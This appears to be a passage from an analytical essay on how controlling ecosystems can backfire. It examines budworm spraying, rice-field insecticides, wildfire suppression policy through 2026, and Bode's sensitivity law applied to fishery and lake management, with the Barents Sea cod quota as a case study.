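New Brunswick's success with early intervention counts against the claim that suppressing a pest always leads to a worse outbreak. It counts less against the conditional claim that Holling and Meffe's paper best supports. Early intervention avoids two of the failures they describe, because it relies on constant monitoring and uses insecticides that spare most of the budworm's natural enemies. The 1978 model also predicts that early treatment can work while a stable low budworm population is still possible, so New Brunswick's results support the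 idea of a threshold.

However, early intervention suppresses natural variation more completely than the old programme did, because it tries to prevent outbreaks altogether. If the pathology is at work, the first decade or so should look like a success (premise 3), and outbreaks normally come only every 30 to 40 years. Brandt and colleagues warn that prevention may work for a time and then become infeasible if the threshold shifts as the forest grows.

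The area that needs treatment each year will be the most useful evidence. If it stays small for several decades while the forest matures, the thesis will have failed in the case that inspired much of it. If it keeps growing, New Brunswick will have only delayed its dependence on spraying. Logging complicates the test because cutting older fir may keep the forest young enough to avoid the problem.

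Controlling the budworm also requires continued funding. The federal government allocated up to 74 million Canadian dollars for the four years to 2022, according to Natural Resources Canada's *Summary of the Joint Audit and Evaluation of the Spruce Budworm* strategy, and a grant for insecticide treatments between October 2025 and March 2026 was worth another 8.6 million. Several countries have eradicated the screwworm fly, but nobody expects to eradicate the budworm, so monitoring has no obvious end date.

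### When insecticide kills the predators

In Asian rice fields, insecticides have caused outbreaks more directly. The brown planthopper is a small insect that sucks sap from rice plants and can kill whole fields. It lays its eggs inside the plant, where many sprays do not reach them. These sprays kill the spiders and predatory bugs outside, so the young planthoppers hatch into a field with few predators.

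Field studies support this explanation. In the Philippines, Peter Kenmore and colleagues (1984) found that natural enemies kept planthoppers scarce in unsprayed fields, while insecticide led to outbreaks. On Java, William Settle and colleagues (1996) found that predators build up early in the season, before pests become numerous, by eating insects that feed on decaying matter and plankton. Early spraying therefore removes the predators just before they are needed to control the pests.

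Indonesia had subsidised insecticides heavily and suffered severe planthopper outbreaks. In November 1986, a presidential instruction banned 57 insecticide products from use on rice, and the government phased out the subsidies over the next few years while training farmers to monitor their fields. Insecticide use fell sharply, and the national rice harvest continued to grow. Farmers were also adopting a new rice variety with some resistance to the planthopper, so the policy's effect is hard to isolate, but the outcome suggests that the harvest did not depend on heavy spraying. Severe outbreaks returned to Java around 2010, after insecticide use had grown again.

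In the budworm equation, killing predators lowers b. If insecticide halves the number of predators, R doubles immediately, even if the forest hasn't changed. This may have happened to some extent in New Brunswick, where Mitchell and Roberts report that fenitrothion affected small birds in the treetops at the doses being used.

The two mechanisms have different consequences when spraying stops. Spiders can return to a rice field within a season or two, so farmers who spray less may soon have fewer pests. A forest that spraying has kept mature still has a high R after the spraying ends, and its managers may have to accept an outbreak, or cut many of the older trees, before predators can control the budworm again.

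## Fire suppression and the loss of mild fires

Fuel in a dry conifer forest has much the same role as the maturing fir had in New Brunswick. Dead branches, needles and crowded young trees build up over decades unless a fire clears them. When crews put out the small fires, the fuel stays and makes a later fire hotter and harder to stop. Fire researchers call this the suppression paradox.

Kreider, Higuera and colleagues (2024), in *Fire suppression makes wildfires more severe and accentuates impacts of climate change*, describe another mechanism, the suppression bias, which operates even when fuel does not build up. Crews can usually put out a fire that creeps along the forest floor in cool weather, but they can do little about one that races through the treetops in a strong wind. The fires that escape are therefore mostly severe. This bias is present from the first season of suppression,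 whereas the paradox, which depends on fuel buildup, takes years or decades to appear.

A hypothetical example shows how the bias works. Suppose that, without suppression, lightning would burn 1,000 hectares of a forest in a year, 800 in mild weather and 200 in hot, windy weather. If most of the trees die on 10 per cent of the mild-weather area and 60 per cent of the hot-weather area, 200 hectares burn severely, a fifth of the total. If crews prevent 95 per cent of the mild-weather burning and 20 per cent of the hot-weather burning, only 200 hectares burn, 100 of them severely. The severe share rises from a fifth to a half, although no fire burns hotter than before and the severely burned area halves.

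Along with this benefit, the crews have prevented 760 hectares of mild burning, which would have removed fuel and left most of the trees alive. The bias causes harm mainly through the paradox, because the fires that are easiest to put out are also the ones that would have limited fuel buildup.

### Simulating the suppression bias

Kreider and colleagues used simulations because almost no real-world comparison is available. Agencies put out some fires even in remote wilderness, and data on firefighting generally cover only the larger fires. For each simulated ignition, they drew a random day from a 150-day fire season, generated daily wind and moisture, and let the fire spread over a uniform slope. They then reran the fire with the same weather and fuel under five policies.

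One of the five policies left the fire alone. Three were versions of regressive suppression, which suppresses mild fire more heavily than intense fire, as a regressive tax takes a larger share of small incomes. Crews first attacked the fire after four hours in the moderate version, two in the high version and one in the maximum version, and then fought whatever escaped that attack. The fifth policy, progressive suppression, skipped the first attack and afterwards suppressed intense fire more heavily than mild fire. No policy could stop the most intense fires.

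The researchers simulated 1,000 ignitions at 25 levels of dryness under each policy and repeated this 40 times, for a total of 5 million fires. They simulated another 5 million at 25 levels of fuel.

They measured severity on an index from 0, for unburned ground, to 3, and counted anything above 2.25 as high severity. Maximum suppression more than doubled the average share of a fire that burned at high severity and raised mean severity by 0.21 points. Without suppression, raising severity by that much would have taken 102 years of modelled climate change or about as many years of fuel accumulation.

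Burned area grows under every policy as the air dries or fuel accumulates, but the rates differ greatly. The table shows how many years burned area took to double.

| Policy | As the air dries | As fuel accumulates |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum suppression | 14 | 19 |
| No suppression | 39 | 94 |
| Progressive suppression | 44 | 133 |

Under maximum suppression, the largest 1 per cent of fires accounted for 91 per cent of the burned area, compared with 4 per cent without suppression. Fire severity also varied less from place to place, so plants and animals that depend on a mixture of lightly and heavily burned ground would find less of it.

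Progressive suppression had the opposite effect. It reduced the share of each fire that burned at high severity by about 17 per cent compared with no suppression, and it lowered mean severity enough to offset 17 years of climate change. Progressive suppression is still a form of control, but it does less harm because it lets mild fires burn. Its advantage shrinks as conditions become hotter and drier, because more fires then burn too intensely to suppress.

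### What the simulation leaves open

Suppression in the model still reduced the total area burned, according to *The fire suppression bias*, the researchers' summary for general readers. Suppression could only slow a fire or put it out, so it cannot have increased the area burned at high severity. The figure that more than doubled is a share, as in the invented example above.

The doubling times also measure only relative growth in burned area. A fire service that lets 1 hectare burn in a damp year and 50 in a dry one has a fiftyfold increase, while one that lets 500 and then 1,000 hectares burn has only a twofold increase but loses far more forest. Kreider and colleagues reply that people adapt to whatever they regard as normal, so a fast increase is itself a burden. That is a reasonable point about planning, but it does not show that the total damage is greater.

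The comparison with 102 years of climate change assumes very high greenhouse gas emissions. If the air dries more slowly, the same increase in severity equals more than 102 years of climate change.

The figure of 4 per cent is probably too low for any real forest. Simulated fires never met a river, a cliff or recently burned ground, so without suppression many of them could grow very large, and no small group accounted for most of the burned area. The 91 per cent is more realistic. In the United States, the largest 1 per cent of fires have made up 98 per cent of the burned area, and crews have contained 97 to 99 per cent of fires before they reached 121 hectares, about the same as in the maximum scenario. But these records can be used to check only the simulations with suppression, because no similar record exists for a country that leaves its fires alone.

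The simulations also treated each fire as if no earlier fire had happened, so they leave out the paradox. The researchers think this makes their estimate of the total effect conservative, because a landscape under heavy suppression would accumulate fuel faster. Field studies would be needed to measure how much the paradox adds.

### Wilderness where managers let fires burn

Illilouette Creek drains a high, forested basin in Yosemite National Park, California, where managers have let many lightning fires burn since 1972. In *Interactions Among Wildland Fires in a Long-Established Sierra Nevada Natural Fire Area* (2009), Brandon Collins and colleagues used maps and satellite images to follow 19 fires there over 31 years. When the weather was not extreme, fires rarely spread into areas that had burned within the previous nine years. The proportions of land burned at low, moderate and high severity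 stayed fairly stable from decade to decade, while another study had found that severe burning was increasing across the Sierra Nevada as a whole.

Gabrielle Boisramé and colleagues (2017) estimated that four decades of this policy had reduced the basin's forest cover by 22 per cent, expanded shrubland by 24 per cent and roughly tripled the area of meadow. The share of rain and snow that ran off into the creek held steady or rose, while it declined in nearby unburned basins. A water manager would probably welcome these changes, but one with a timber quota would not, which helps to explain why the experiment took place in a national park.

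Illilouette is a single basin, partly surrounded by bare granite and far from any town. Sean Parks and colleagues (2015) looked for the same effect in four large wilderness areas of the western United States and found it in all of them. Burned ground limited the spread of later fires for 6 to 18 years, depending on the area, but much less reliably in extreme weather. A mild fire therefore gives only temporary protection, and managers would have to let fires return repeatedly to maintain it.

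Studies of prescribed fire, which crews light in suitable weather, provide further evidence that fuel matters. Kimberley Davis and colleagues (2024) combined the results of 40 studies in western conifer forests and found that prescribed fire reduced the severity of later wildfires by more than 60 per cent. Thinning without burning reduced it by less than half as much. Prescribed fire is also not subject to the suppression bias, because nobody tries to put it out as long as it burns as planned.

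These studies support the paradox more directly than the bias. A fire that stops at the edge of a recent burn has run short of fuel, as the paradox predicts. Either mechanism could explain the stable severity at Illilouette. Kreider and colleagues cite studies that found lower and more varied severity in protected areas, where agencies suppress fewer fires, and they consider these areas the closest existing examples of progressive suppression. But protected areas also have less logging and fewer roads, so less suppression may explain only part of the difference.

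### The dispute over chaparral

Chaparral is the dense evergreen shrubland that covers many hillsides in southern California. In *Fire Mosaics in Southern California and Northern Baja California*, the geographer Richard Minnich (1983) used satellite images from 1972 to 1980 to compare it with similar shrubland in Mexico, where the authorities did little to fight fires. Minnich found that suppression reduced the number of chaparral fires but not the area they burned, so California had fewer and larger ones. Minnich argued that frequent small fires had created a patchwork of young and old brush in which the young patches stopped later fires, and that suppression had destroyed it.

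Jon Keeley, C. J. Fotheringham and Marco Morais (1999) tested this explanation in *Reexamining Fire Suppression Impacts on Brushland Fire Regimes*, using California's fire records since 1910. They found that neither the number of fires nor the area burned had declined, and that fires had not grown larger, whereas Minnich's explanation implied fewer, larger fires as firefighting improved. A growing population was starting more fires, and the researchers suggested that suppression had offset much of this increase. They also found that large fires did not depend on old brush, since a strong, dry wind can drive flames through young stands too.

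The two sides also disagree about the evidence from before modern firefighting. Keeley and Paul Zedler (2009) estimated that the Santiago Canyon fire of 1889 burned about 125,000 hectares of southern California, long before any agency could have disrupted a patchwork. Brett Goforth and Minnich (2007) had argued that newspapers of the time greatly exaggerated such fires. Keeley and Fotheringham questioned the comparison with Mexico because winds and land use differ across the border. Minnich defended it and used old aerial photographs to extend the Mexican record back to about 1920.

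Keeley's side has the better case, mainly because California's fire record did not show the trend that Minnich's explanation requires. Later fires also support Keeley's side, since parts of southern California that burned in October 2003 burned again in October 2007, when the brush was only four years old.

The suppression bias probably applies only weakly to chaparral. Its fires usually burn the whole canopy, so there are few mild fires for suppression to eliminate. Suppression may still shift burning towards windy days, since crews put out most fires that start in calm weather. But the greater danger to chaparral is too much fire. Some of its shrubs regrow only from seed and need a decade or more between fires to replenish their seed supply. Where fires are more frequent, weedy grasses replace these shrubs. Suppression may therefore be protecting the shrubland's resilience.

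### Where the argument holds

The case against suppression is strongest in forests that used to burn often and mildly. These include the ponderosa pine forests of the American West and many of its drier mixed conifer forests, where a surface fire once passed through every few years or decades. Several decades of suppression in these forests prevent several such fires, which lets young trees grow tall enough to carry flames to the canopy.

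High in the Rocky Mountains, forests of lodgepole pine, spruce and fir naturally burn at intervals of a century or more, in severe fires during exceptional droughts. Tania Schoennagel, Thomas Veblen and William Romme (2004), in *The Interaction of Fire, Fuels, and Climate across Rocky Mountain Forests*, concluded that fire suppression had changed these forests little. They were dense before anyone fought fires in them, and a few decades without fire is normal for them.

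Drought and wind explain the best-known example, the Yellowstone fires of 1988, better than fire suppression does. Those fires burned 1.4 million acres (about 570,000 hectares) in and around the national park. Chaney, Alonzo and colleagues (2026), a team from newsrooms in six western states, quote the journalist Tim Egan, who blames the fires partly on the timber that suppression had left standing. But much of the forest that burned is lodgepole pine, and Romme and Don Despain (1989) found from tree ages that fires on a similar scale had burned there around 1700.

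Sagebrush country is harder to classify. Johanna Nosal, a former Forest Service forester, told Chaney and colleagues that suppression had let pinyon pine and juniper spread into it. Elsewhere in the same region, the main threat is cheatgrass, an introduced annual that dries out early in summer, burns easily and comes back thicker after each fire, so putting fires out can protect the native shrubs.

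Severe fire can also push a dry conifer forest across a threshold. Pines need surviving trees nearby to supply seed, so a large area without any may become shrubland or grassland, especially if the climate has grown too hot for seedlings. Kreider and colleagues expect such shifts to become more likely as severe fires make up more of the total. A shift like this would turn a fuel problem into the pathology, because the forest would have lost resilience as well as trees. The simulation did not include regrowth, so it cannot show how often this happens.

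### From the 10 a.m. rule to managed fire

In 1910 the Big Burn swept across more than 3 million acres (1.2 million hectares) of Montana and Idaho in 36 hours, destroying five towns and killing at least 85 people. The young US Forest Service wanted to show that it could protect its forests, and stories of heroism from the fire helped it win public support. *Trump administration seeks to stomp out all fires quickly* (Bellisle and Brown, 2026) reports that from 1935 agencies had to put out each new fire by 10 a.m. the following day.

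The 10 a.m. rule is an almost pure case of command and control. It set one target for every kind of vegetation, and anyone could check whether crews had met it. It also seemed to work for decades, partly because the middle of the century was moist.

Researchers began to notice the build-up of fuel in the 1960s. The Forest Service relaxed the rule in 1971 to let some remote fires burn and abandoned it in 1978. But crews kept putting out nearly all fires while they were small. Nosal recalled that almost every administration had at least one year when officials wanted no managed fires. The decades after 1978 are therefore a poor test of what happens when agencies let fires burn.

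Meanwhile, federal spending on fire suppression passed 2 billion dollars in 2017, six times as much as in the 1990s, and more houses stood in places likely to burn. Houses make a fire harder to fight, because some of the crew have to protect them instead of working on the fire's edge. They also make letting a fire burn riskier for the official who decides to do it. Bobbie Scopa, who fought fires for 45 years, told Chaney and colleagues that whoever deliberately leaves a fire alone will "own every bad thing that can happen".

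### The return of full suppression

In June 2025, five months after fires devastated parts of Los Angeles, President Donald Trump issued an executive order on wildfire. People in the wildfire community told Chaney and colleagues that drafts had included a return to the 10 a.m. rule. The final order set no such deadline, but it led to a reorganisation. In September, the Department of the Interior's *Departments of Interior and Agriculture Announce Wildland Fire Service Plan* (2025) set out plans for a new US Wildland Fire Service, which took over the firefighters of four land agencies in January 2026.

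Interior Secretary Doug Burgum told senior staff on 8 April to presume "a full suppression strategy" for every wildfire on the department's land, according to *Burgum's wildfire mandate* (Richards, 2026). Three weeks later Tom Schultz, chief of the Forest Service, applied the same strategy to every unplanned fire in the national forests in the *Chiefs 2026 Fire Letter of Intent* (U.S. Forest Service, 2026). The Forest Service is part of the Department of Agriculture and handles most US wildfires.

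Schultz argued that small fires are safer for crews and towns and cheaper to deal with. Schultz wrote that national forests had more fires in 2025 than in any year since 2016, but the burned area was only about half the ten-year average. In a USDA statement (2026), Agriculture Secretary Brooke Rollins likewise said that putting fires out quickly would protect forests and rural communities. But one good year is not enough to separate the effect of suppression from that of the weather, and Holling and Meffe would also expect such a year early on.

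Officials also pointed to the season's very low snowfall and the exceptionally dry conditions across the West. Burgum warned that small fires could quickly become dangerous in such conditions (Richards, 2026, *Trump's fire chief defends crackdown on letting wildfires burn*). Brian Fennessy, who leads the new fire service, challenged critics to say where in the West they would want a fire that summer. Utah's natural resources director, Jamie Barnes, supported full suppression for similar reasons (Zinshteyn, 2026, *Fight all fires or let some burn?*).

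The Dragon Bravo fire strengthens their case. Lightning started it on the North Rim of the Grand Canyon in July 2025, and managers at first tried to confine it instead of putting it out. A week later, strong winds drove it into the historic Grand Canyon Lodge, which burned down.

Full suppression is a defensible response to one very dry summer, and skipping one year of managed fire adds little fuel. In the simulation by Kreider and colleagues, medium-sized dead branches increase by 0.036 tonnes per hectare a year from about 11 tonnes, or a third of one per cent. Skipping managed fire repeatedly does the damage. Dry summers are becoming more common, so a rule that suspends managed fire in every dry year may eventually suspend it in most years.

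Critics doubt that the policy can achieve much even in the short term. Bellisle and Brown report that the four Interior agencies already put out 98 per cent of their fires, and that those that escape tend to be too fast, too remote or too numerous to stop. Fighting fires more aggressively will therefore prevent few of the worst ones, but it will put out the mild ones that managers used to leave alone.

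Scopa estimated that federal agencies would need another 30,000 to 40,000 firefighters to attempt full suppression, and would still fail. The Forest Service has about 11,800, and the Wildland Fire Service has fewer than 6,000 staff. From 18 July the country was at its highest level of wildfire alert, and managers of a nearly 130,000-acre fire in western Utah asked several times for crews and engines that never came. Sending crews to small fires in remote country leaves fewer available for large fires near towns.

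The policy contributed to the deaths of four firefighters in Colorado, according to a federal investigation described in ABC News' *Investigation says understaffing and unexpected fire behavior led to firefighter deaths* (2026). On 27 June, a helicopter crew went to fight small lightning fires in a wilderness area although extreme fire weather was forecast, and strong winds drove a larger fire over them. The investigators concluded that the crew was sent because of the wish to attack new fires while they were small. They also blamed understaffing, a shortage of trained employees and the fire's unexpected behaviour. Managers had wanted to protect a community downwind, keep cheatgrass from spreading and save the habitat of the sage-grouse, a ground-nesting bird, so their reasons for suppression were partly ecological.

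The reorganisation may last longer than the dry weather. Land managers at the Interior Department used to have the final say on whether a fire could burn for the good of the land. Fennessy told reporters that the fire service now makes that decision. Steve Ellis, a retired deputy director of the Bureau of Land Management, warned that separating firefighters from forest managers would make firefighting less safe and put communities at greater risk. The separation also resembles premise 5 of Holling and Meffe's argument, in which an agency concentrates on efficient control and loses touch with the ecosystem, because the land managers who would first notice fuel building up no longer decide whether a fire can burn.

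Full suppression in 2026 is less rigid than the old rule. Schultz described fire as a natural and necessary part of the landscape, let crews work from a distance where a direct attack would be unsafe, and kept prescribed burning in the areas at highest risk. Nosal doubts that prescribed burning will ever replace the mild fires that crews put out, because far more land needs to burn each year than crews can burn on purpose.

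Kreider and colleagues suggest that agencies instead put out every fire near houses and, where it is safe, let mild fires spread in remote forest. Even a change from maximum to moderate suppression greatly reduced the bias in their simulation. They acknowledge that people would have to live with light smoke more often, and that many agencies and much of the public still expect crews to put out every fire.

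*America is losing its war against wildfire* (Betancourt, 2026) describes an opportunity to let a mild fire burn in the Six Rivers National Forest in northern California in August 2023. Lightning had started fires in about two dozen places, but rain had fallen since, and fog settled in the canyons each morning. Dan Dallas, who came from Colorado to command the response, had returned to some places as many as four times to keep fire away from the same towns, and had concluded that this was only "deferring risk". The local forest supervisor, the Karuk Tribe and Dallas all wanted to let the fire creep along the forest floor for as long as the mild weather lasted. Under the instructions for 2026, a supervisor in the same conditions would have to pursue full suppression.

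## Steady yields now, larger swings later

Spraying and firefighting cause trouble by letting a slowly changing variable build up. A manager who only evens out yearly ups and downs may still put an ecosystem at risk, because reducing short-term swings can make long-term ones larger. A lake or fish stock can often absorb one bad year, but many in a row may push it over a threshold.

### Fast and slow swings

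A record of yearly catches contains swings of many lengths. A variance spectrum shows how much of the variance comes from swings that repeat every two years, every five, every twenty and so on. Yearly figures can't show swings shorter than two years, because each swing must include at least one high year and one low year.

If each year's shock is independent of the one before, every frequency contributes equally to the variance. Researchers call this white noise, because white light mixes all colours. Arnoldi, Loreau and Haegeman (2015), in *Resilience, reactivity and variability*, attribute it to an environment that fluctuates "randomly and without memory". In red noise, slow swings dominate, as low frequencies do in red light, so bad years tend to follow bad years. Many ecological records are red, according to Carpenter, Brock and colleagues (2015), in *Allowing variance may enlarge the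 safe operating space for exploited ecosystems*.

A small example shows how smoothing turns white noise red. Suppose that a fleet's catch differs from its average by an independent shock e(t) each year, with a variance of 1. The manager dislikes abrupt changes and adjusts the quota so that 60 per cent of each shock carries over into the next year. The difference from the average becomes

y(t) = e(t) + 0.6·e(t − 1)

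Without smoothing, a single year with 10 extra tonnes produces a rise of 10 and then a fall of 10. With smoothing, the catch is still 6 tonnes above average the following year, so the changes are +10, −4 and −6. The squared changes add up to 152 instead of 200, and the variance of the year-to-year change falls in the same proportion, from 2 to 1.52.

During a run of good years, however, the carry-over adds up. If every year brings a shock of +10, the catch stays 16 tonnes above average. The slowest swings are therefore 1.6 times as large as before, and their variance is 2.56 times as large. If the shocks alternate between +10 and −10, the catch moves only 4 tonnes above or below average. Swings with a period of more than about 3.4 years grow, and shorter ones shrink.

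| Variance of | Independent shocks | Smoothed shocks |
|---|---|---|
| Change from one year to the next | 2 | 1.52 |
| Yearly catch | 1 | 1.36 |
| Total catch over ten years | 10 | 24.4 |
| Slowest swings, relative to before | 1 | 2.56 |
| Two-year swings, relative to before | 1 | 0.16 |

A cannery that plans each year from the previous year's catch would welcome the change, but a bank making ten-year loans would not, because the total catch over the ten years is more than twice as variable.

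### Bode's law

The example obeys a law that the American engineer Hendrik Bode published in 1945. It applies to feedback, in which a controller measures a system's output and corrects it. The sensitivity S is the factor by which feedback multiplies a disturbance of a given frequency. Feedback damps the disturbance if S is below 1 and amplifies it if S is above 1. For a system that changes in steps, such as years, Emami-Naeini and de Roover (2019), in *Bode's Sensitivity Integral Constraints*, give the law as

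∫ ln|S(ω)| dω = 0

where ln is the natural logarithm and the integral runs over all frequencies ω, from 0 to 2π. Halving the disturbances in one band of frequencies, for example, means doubling them in another band of the same width, or amplifying them less across a wider one. In the fishery example, smoothing damps about 40 per cent of the frequency range and amplifies the other 60 per cent more gently, and the logarithms cancel exactly.

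Engineers call this the waterbed effect, because pushing down on one part of a waterbed raises another. Stein (2003), in *Respect the Unstable*, compares a control system designer to a ditch digger, who can move dirt but cannot get rid of it.

The law in this form requires the system to be linear, meaning that doubling a disturbance doubles the response, and its rules to stay the same over time. The system must also be stable both with and without the feedback. The correction must come after the shock, so a manager with a good forecast may be able to do better.

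If the system is unstable without control, the integral is positive, so amplification outweighs damping. In one of Emami-Naeini and de Roover's examples, a magnetic levitation device, any displacement would grow by 22 per cent at each step without correction. Stein uses the same principle to explain why a person can balance a long stick on end but not a very short one, which falls too quickly for human reactions. A manager who tries to hold a fish stock on the ridge between two valleys would face a similar difficulty.

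Engineers often suppress slow disturbances and accept larger fast ones in exchange, which Bode's law allows. Suppose that the shocks to a fishery are already red, with 80 per cent of each year's departure from average persisting into the next year. If the new part of each shock has a variance of 1, the total variance is about 2.8. A manager who cancels the persistent part reduces the total to 1 and makes the fishery steadier over decades, but the variance of the year-to-year change rises from 1.1 to 2.

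### Why thresholds make slow swings dangerous

Suppose that 90 per cent of any gain or loss in a fish stock remains a year later. Independent yearly shocks with a variance of 1 then give the stock a variance of about 5.3. If a manager smooths the shocks as in the first example, the stock's variance rises to about 12.8.

Suppose the danger level is six units below the stock's average. If the shocks follow a bell curve, the stock is below that level in about 0.4 per cent of years without smoothing and about 4.7 per cent with it. Smoothing also raises the total variance of the shocks to 1.36, but independent shocks with that variance would put the stock below the danger level in only about 1.2 per cent of years, so most of the added risk comes from bad years clustering.

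This calculation treats the stock as linear, so it always recovers. In a system with two stable states, a single crossing may be permanent.

### Three ecosystems with two stable states

Carpenter and colleagues used three existing models to test whether smoothing has the same effect in ecosystems that do have thresholds. They judged each policy by the ecosystem's safe operating space, the range of conditions in which the ecosystem is unlikely to cross a known threshold. A manager can let it vary freely inside this space instead of correcting every departure from a fixed target.

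The lake model represents Lake Mendota in Wisconsin. Without random shocks, the water stays clear as long as less than 1.47 grams of phosphorus per square metre enters the lake each year. This range is the safe operating space for clear water. Between 1.47 and 1.84 grams, phosphorus cycles between the sediment and the water. Above 1.84 grams, the lake settles into a turbid state with algal blooms.

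The simulated manager runs a point source of phosphorus, such as a sewage plant, and makes small, brief changes to its discharge to offset recent shocks. These changes reduced the variance of phosphorus in the water for swings shorter than about six years but increased it for longer ones. Over 5,000 time steps at each load, the lake spent less time in the clear state than it did without the changes, and it began to leave that state at lower loads.

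In the fishery model, the population has a high and a low stable state, and it collapses to the low one if the harvest rate rises too far. In one version, the manager smooths the environmental shocks directly, and the population collapses at a lower harvest rate than it does without smoothing.

Few managers can smooth out ocean weather, so the researchers also simulated one who adjusts the total catch each year to make it steadier. Again, the population collapsed at a lower harvest rate. But this policy also raised the average harvest slightly, so the extra fishing accounts for some of the damage. The simulation with smoothed shocks isolates the spectrum's effect better, but it is less realistic.

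In the rangeland model, grass competes with woody plants while cattle eat the grass. Managers can steady the supply of grass by burning, cutting or poisoning the woody plants at the right times. Without any smoothing, grass declined gradually as the researchers added cattle, and then levelled off. When the manager reduced the short-term variance, the grass collapsed at a lower stocking density and woody plants took over completely. When the manager instead reduced the slow swings and accepted larger fast ones, grass remained plentiful at every stocking density the researchers tried.

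The rangeland result fits Bode's law better than it fits a general warning against control. Both managers controlled the woody plants, and how well the grass did depended on which swings they suppressed. But Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that the public may reject a policy that makes yields less predictable from year to year, even if it protects the ecosystem.

These results also complicate premise 4 of Holling and Meffe's argument, that control reduces an ecosystem's resilience. Smoothing the phosphorus discharge did not change the part of the lake model that sets the thresholds at 1.47 and 1.84 grams. At a given load, the lake could presumably absorb as large a disturbance as before, but it now faced larger slow disturbances. The safe operating space shrank because a manager had to stay further below the same threshold. Control can therefore lead to a collapse even when resilience,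 in the strict sense, has not declined.

### What the models leave open

Carpenter and colleagues describe their models as a limited family, and all three have thresholds that the modellers knew in advance. In an ecosystem with a single stable state, larger slow swings would still do harm, but the ecosystem would recover. The researchers also note that no theory for nonlinear ecosystems is as complete as Bode's law. The law explains why variance might move to longer periods, but it cannot show that a particular lake will turn murky.

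Engineers have extended the law to some nonlinear systems by measuring randomness instead of sensitivity. *Stationary and Ergodic Properties of Stochastic Non-Linear Systems Controlled over Communication Channels* (2015) compares how fast new randomness appears in the controlled output with how fast the shocks supply it. *Fundamental Limits of Controlled Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (2020) discusses similar limits for any stabilising controller that cannot see the future, including one that learns. In the first fishery example, someone who knew every past shock would still predict next year's catch with an error variance of 1, the same as before the smoothing. These limits concern unpredictability but do not locate thresholds, so the ecological claim still depends on simulations.

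Steady catches can also cause harm in a simpler way that doesn't involve the spectrum. Suppose a stock of N thousand tonnes grows by N(1 − N/100) thousand tonnes a year. A fleet that takes 30 per cent of the stock each year holds it at 70 and catches 21. A fleet with a fixed quota of 21 can also hold the stock at 70, but the quota creates a threshold at 30, below which the stock grows by less than the fleet catches. If disease reduces the stock to 25, it grows by about 19 a year. The first fleet then takes 7.5 and the stock recovers, while the second keeps taking 21 and drives the stock to extinction.

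The fixed quota makes this fishery less resilient in the strict sense, as premise 4 requires. The alternative is a catch that falls whenever the stock does. Fishing families could cover some of the lean years with savings or insurance, which would steady their income while the catch still varied.

Real fisheries are harder to compare. In simulations of North Sea cod, *Robust fisheries management strategies under deep uncertainty* (2024) found no completely safe level for either a fixed catch or a fixed harvest rate, and even a ban on fishing left a notable risk of missing the sustainability goal. That risk rose to about 50 per cent at a harvest rate of 20 per cent and approached 100 per cent at 25 per cent. With fixed catches, it rose more evenly, to about 80 per cent at 200,000 tonnes a year. The size of the catch clearly matters, whether or not it stays the same every year.

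### Limiting changes in the cod quota

Goto, Filin and colleagues (2021), in *Tradeoffs of managing cod as a sustainable resource in fluctuating environments*, tested a policy used for the world's largest cod stock, in the Barents Sea. Norway and Russia, which share the stock, have limited how much the quota can change from one year to the next since the early 2000s. They first set the limit at 10 per cent and later relaxed it to 20 per cent.

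The researchers built their model on 27 years of monitoring. It follows cod from age 1 to 15 as the sea temperature and the supply of capelin, the small fish that cod mainly eat, change. When capelin are scarce, adult cod eat more young cod. The researchers ran the model to 2090 under nine policies, one with no limit on quota changes and eight with limits between 5 and 50 per cent, running each policy 25 times.

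Tight limits raised the average catch by 10 to 22 per cent but enlarged the stock's natural swings, which last about nine years. With limits of 30 per cent or looser, the adult stock had a less than 2 per cent chance of falling below 220,000 tonnes, the level at which managers expect reproduction to suffer. With tighter limits, the risk reached 6.5 per cent, above the 5 per cent managers consider acceptable.

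Most of this happens because the quota lags behind the stock. When the stock grows, the limit holds the quota back, so the stock grows further. When the stock begins to shrink, the quota is still catching up with the earlier growth, so fishing pressure keeps rising. Once the adult stock drops below 460,000 tonnes, the limit no longer applies and fishing pressure falls sharply. Catches can therefore change abruptly, even though managers adopted the rule to keep them steady.

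The many adult cod that build up under tight limits also eat more of the young, which makes the swings worse. When the researchers left out cannibalism, catches changed by less than 2 per cent a year on average and the 10 per cent limit never came into effect. An earlier official evaluation, which held environmental conditions constant, found that the limit made catches less variable. The danger therefore seems to depend on the stock already having strong cycles.

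This is the best support so far for the claim that steady yields lead to larger swings, because the model reproduces a real stock and a real rule. The evidence is stronger for a shift to slower swings than for a shift to another stable state, since a stock below 220,000 tonnes may still recover. Goto and colleagues assumed that scientists count the cod without error and that fleets catch exactly their quota, and they expect the true risk to be higher.

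The history of the fishery is consistent with the simulation but cannot confirm it. The quota reached about a million tonnes in 2014, the highest in more than three decades, after several strong generations of young cod. For 2025, Norway and Russia set it at 340,000 tonnes. Nobody knows how large that swing would have been without the limit. A proper test would need several such swings, in stocks with a limit and in stocks without one.

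Results for other stocks are mixed. Goto and colleagues cite simulations of more than a dozen fish stocks in the northeast Atlantic, in which limits on yearly changes made yields steadier in some cases and less steady in others, and had little effect in the rest. The outcome depended on the state of the stock, the life history of the species and the timing of management decisions.

Holmgren, Norrström and colleagues (2014) are more encouraging about control in *A Concept of Bayesian Regulation in Fisheries Management*. Every harvest rule they simulated reduced the variability of the stock, and one version of their own rule also reduced variation in yield, which shows that a steadier yield and a steadier stock can sometimes go together. They suggest that earlier studies may have found the opposite because those studies assumed perfect control over fishing. Their result does not contradict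 Bode's law, since control can lower the total variance when it suppresses the slow swings in red noise.

### Robust to familiar shocks, fragile to others

Bode's law describes a trade-off between fast and slow disturbances. In *Panaceas, Uncertainty, and the Robust Control Framework in Sustainability Science* (2007), John Anderies and colleagues looked for a similar trade-off between different kinds of disturbance. They used a standard fishery model to compare how well many harvest policies performed when the manager's figures were wrong. The policy that performed best with correct figures could do badly after small errors. Policies that were less sensitive to errors about the fish, such as their growth rate, were more sensitive to errors about economic conditions.

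Carpenter and colleagues give two examples from irrigated farming. Farmers in Australia's Goulburn-Broken catchment specialised in high-value crops and became good at handling the weather and price changes that affect those crops. But their standardised growing methods made the groundwater salty and brought the whole region close to a threshold. In Nepal, the Pumpa irrigation system became well suited to particular fluctuations in climate and water flow, which left it vulnerable to long-term changes in the climate and in the institutions that manage the water.

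The Australian case resembles the budworm forests more than the waterbed effect, because salt built up slowly while the farms prospered. Unlike Bode's law, the trade-off between kinds of shock is not a proven conservation law for ecosystems. A badly run fishery can probably become more robust to several kinds of shock at once, for example by catching fewer fish. The trade-off matters most to managers who have already adapted closely to the shocks they know.

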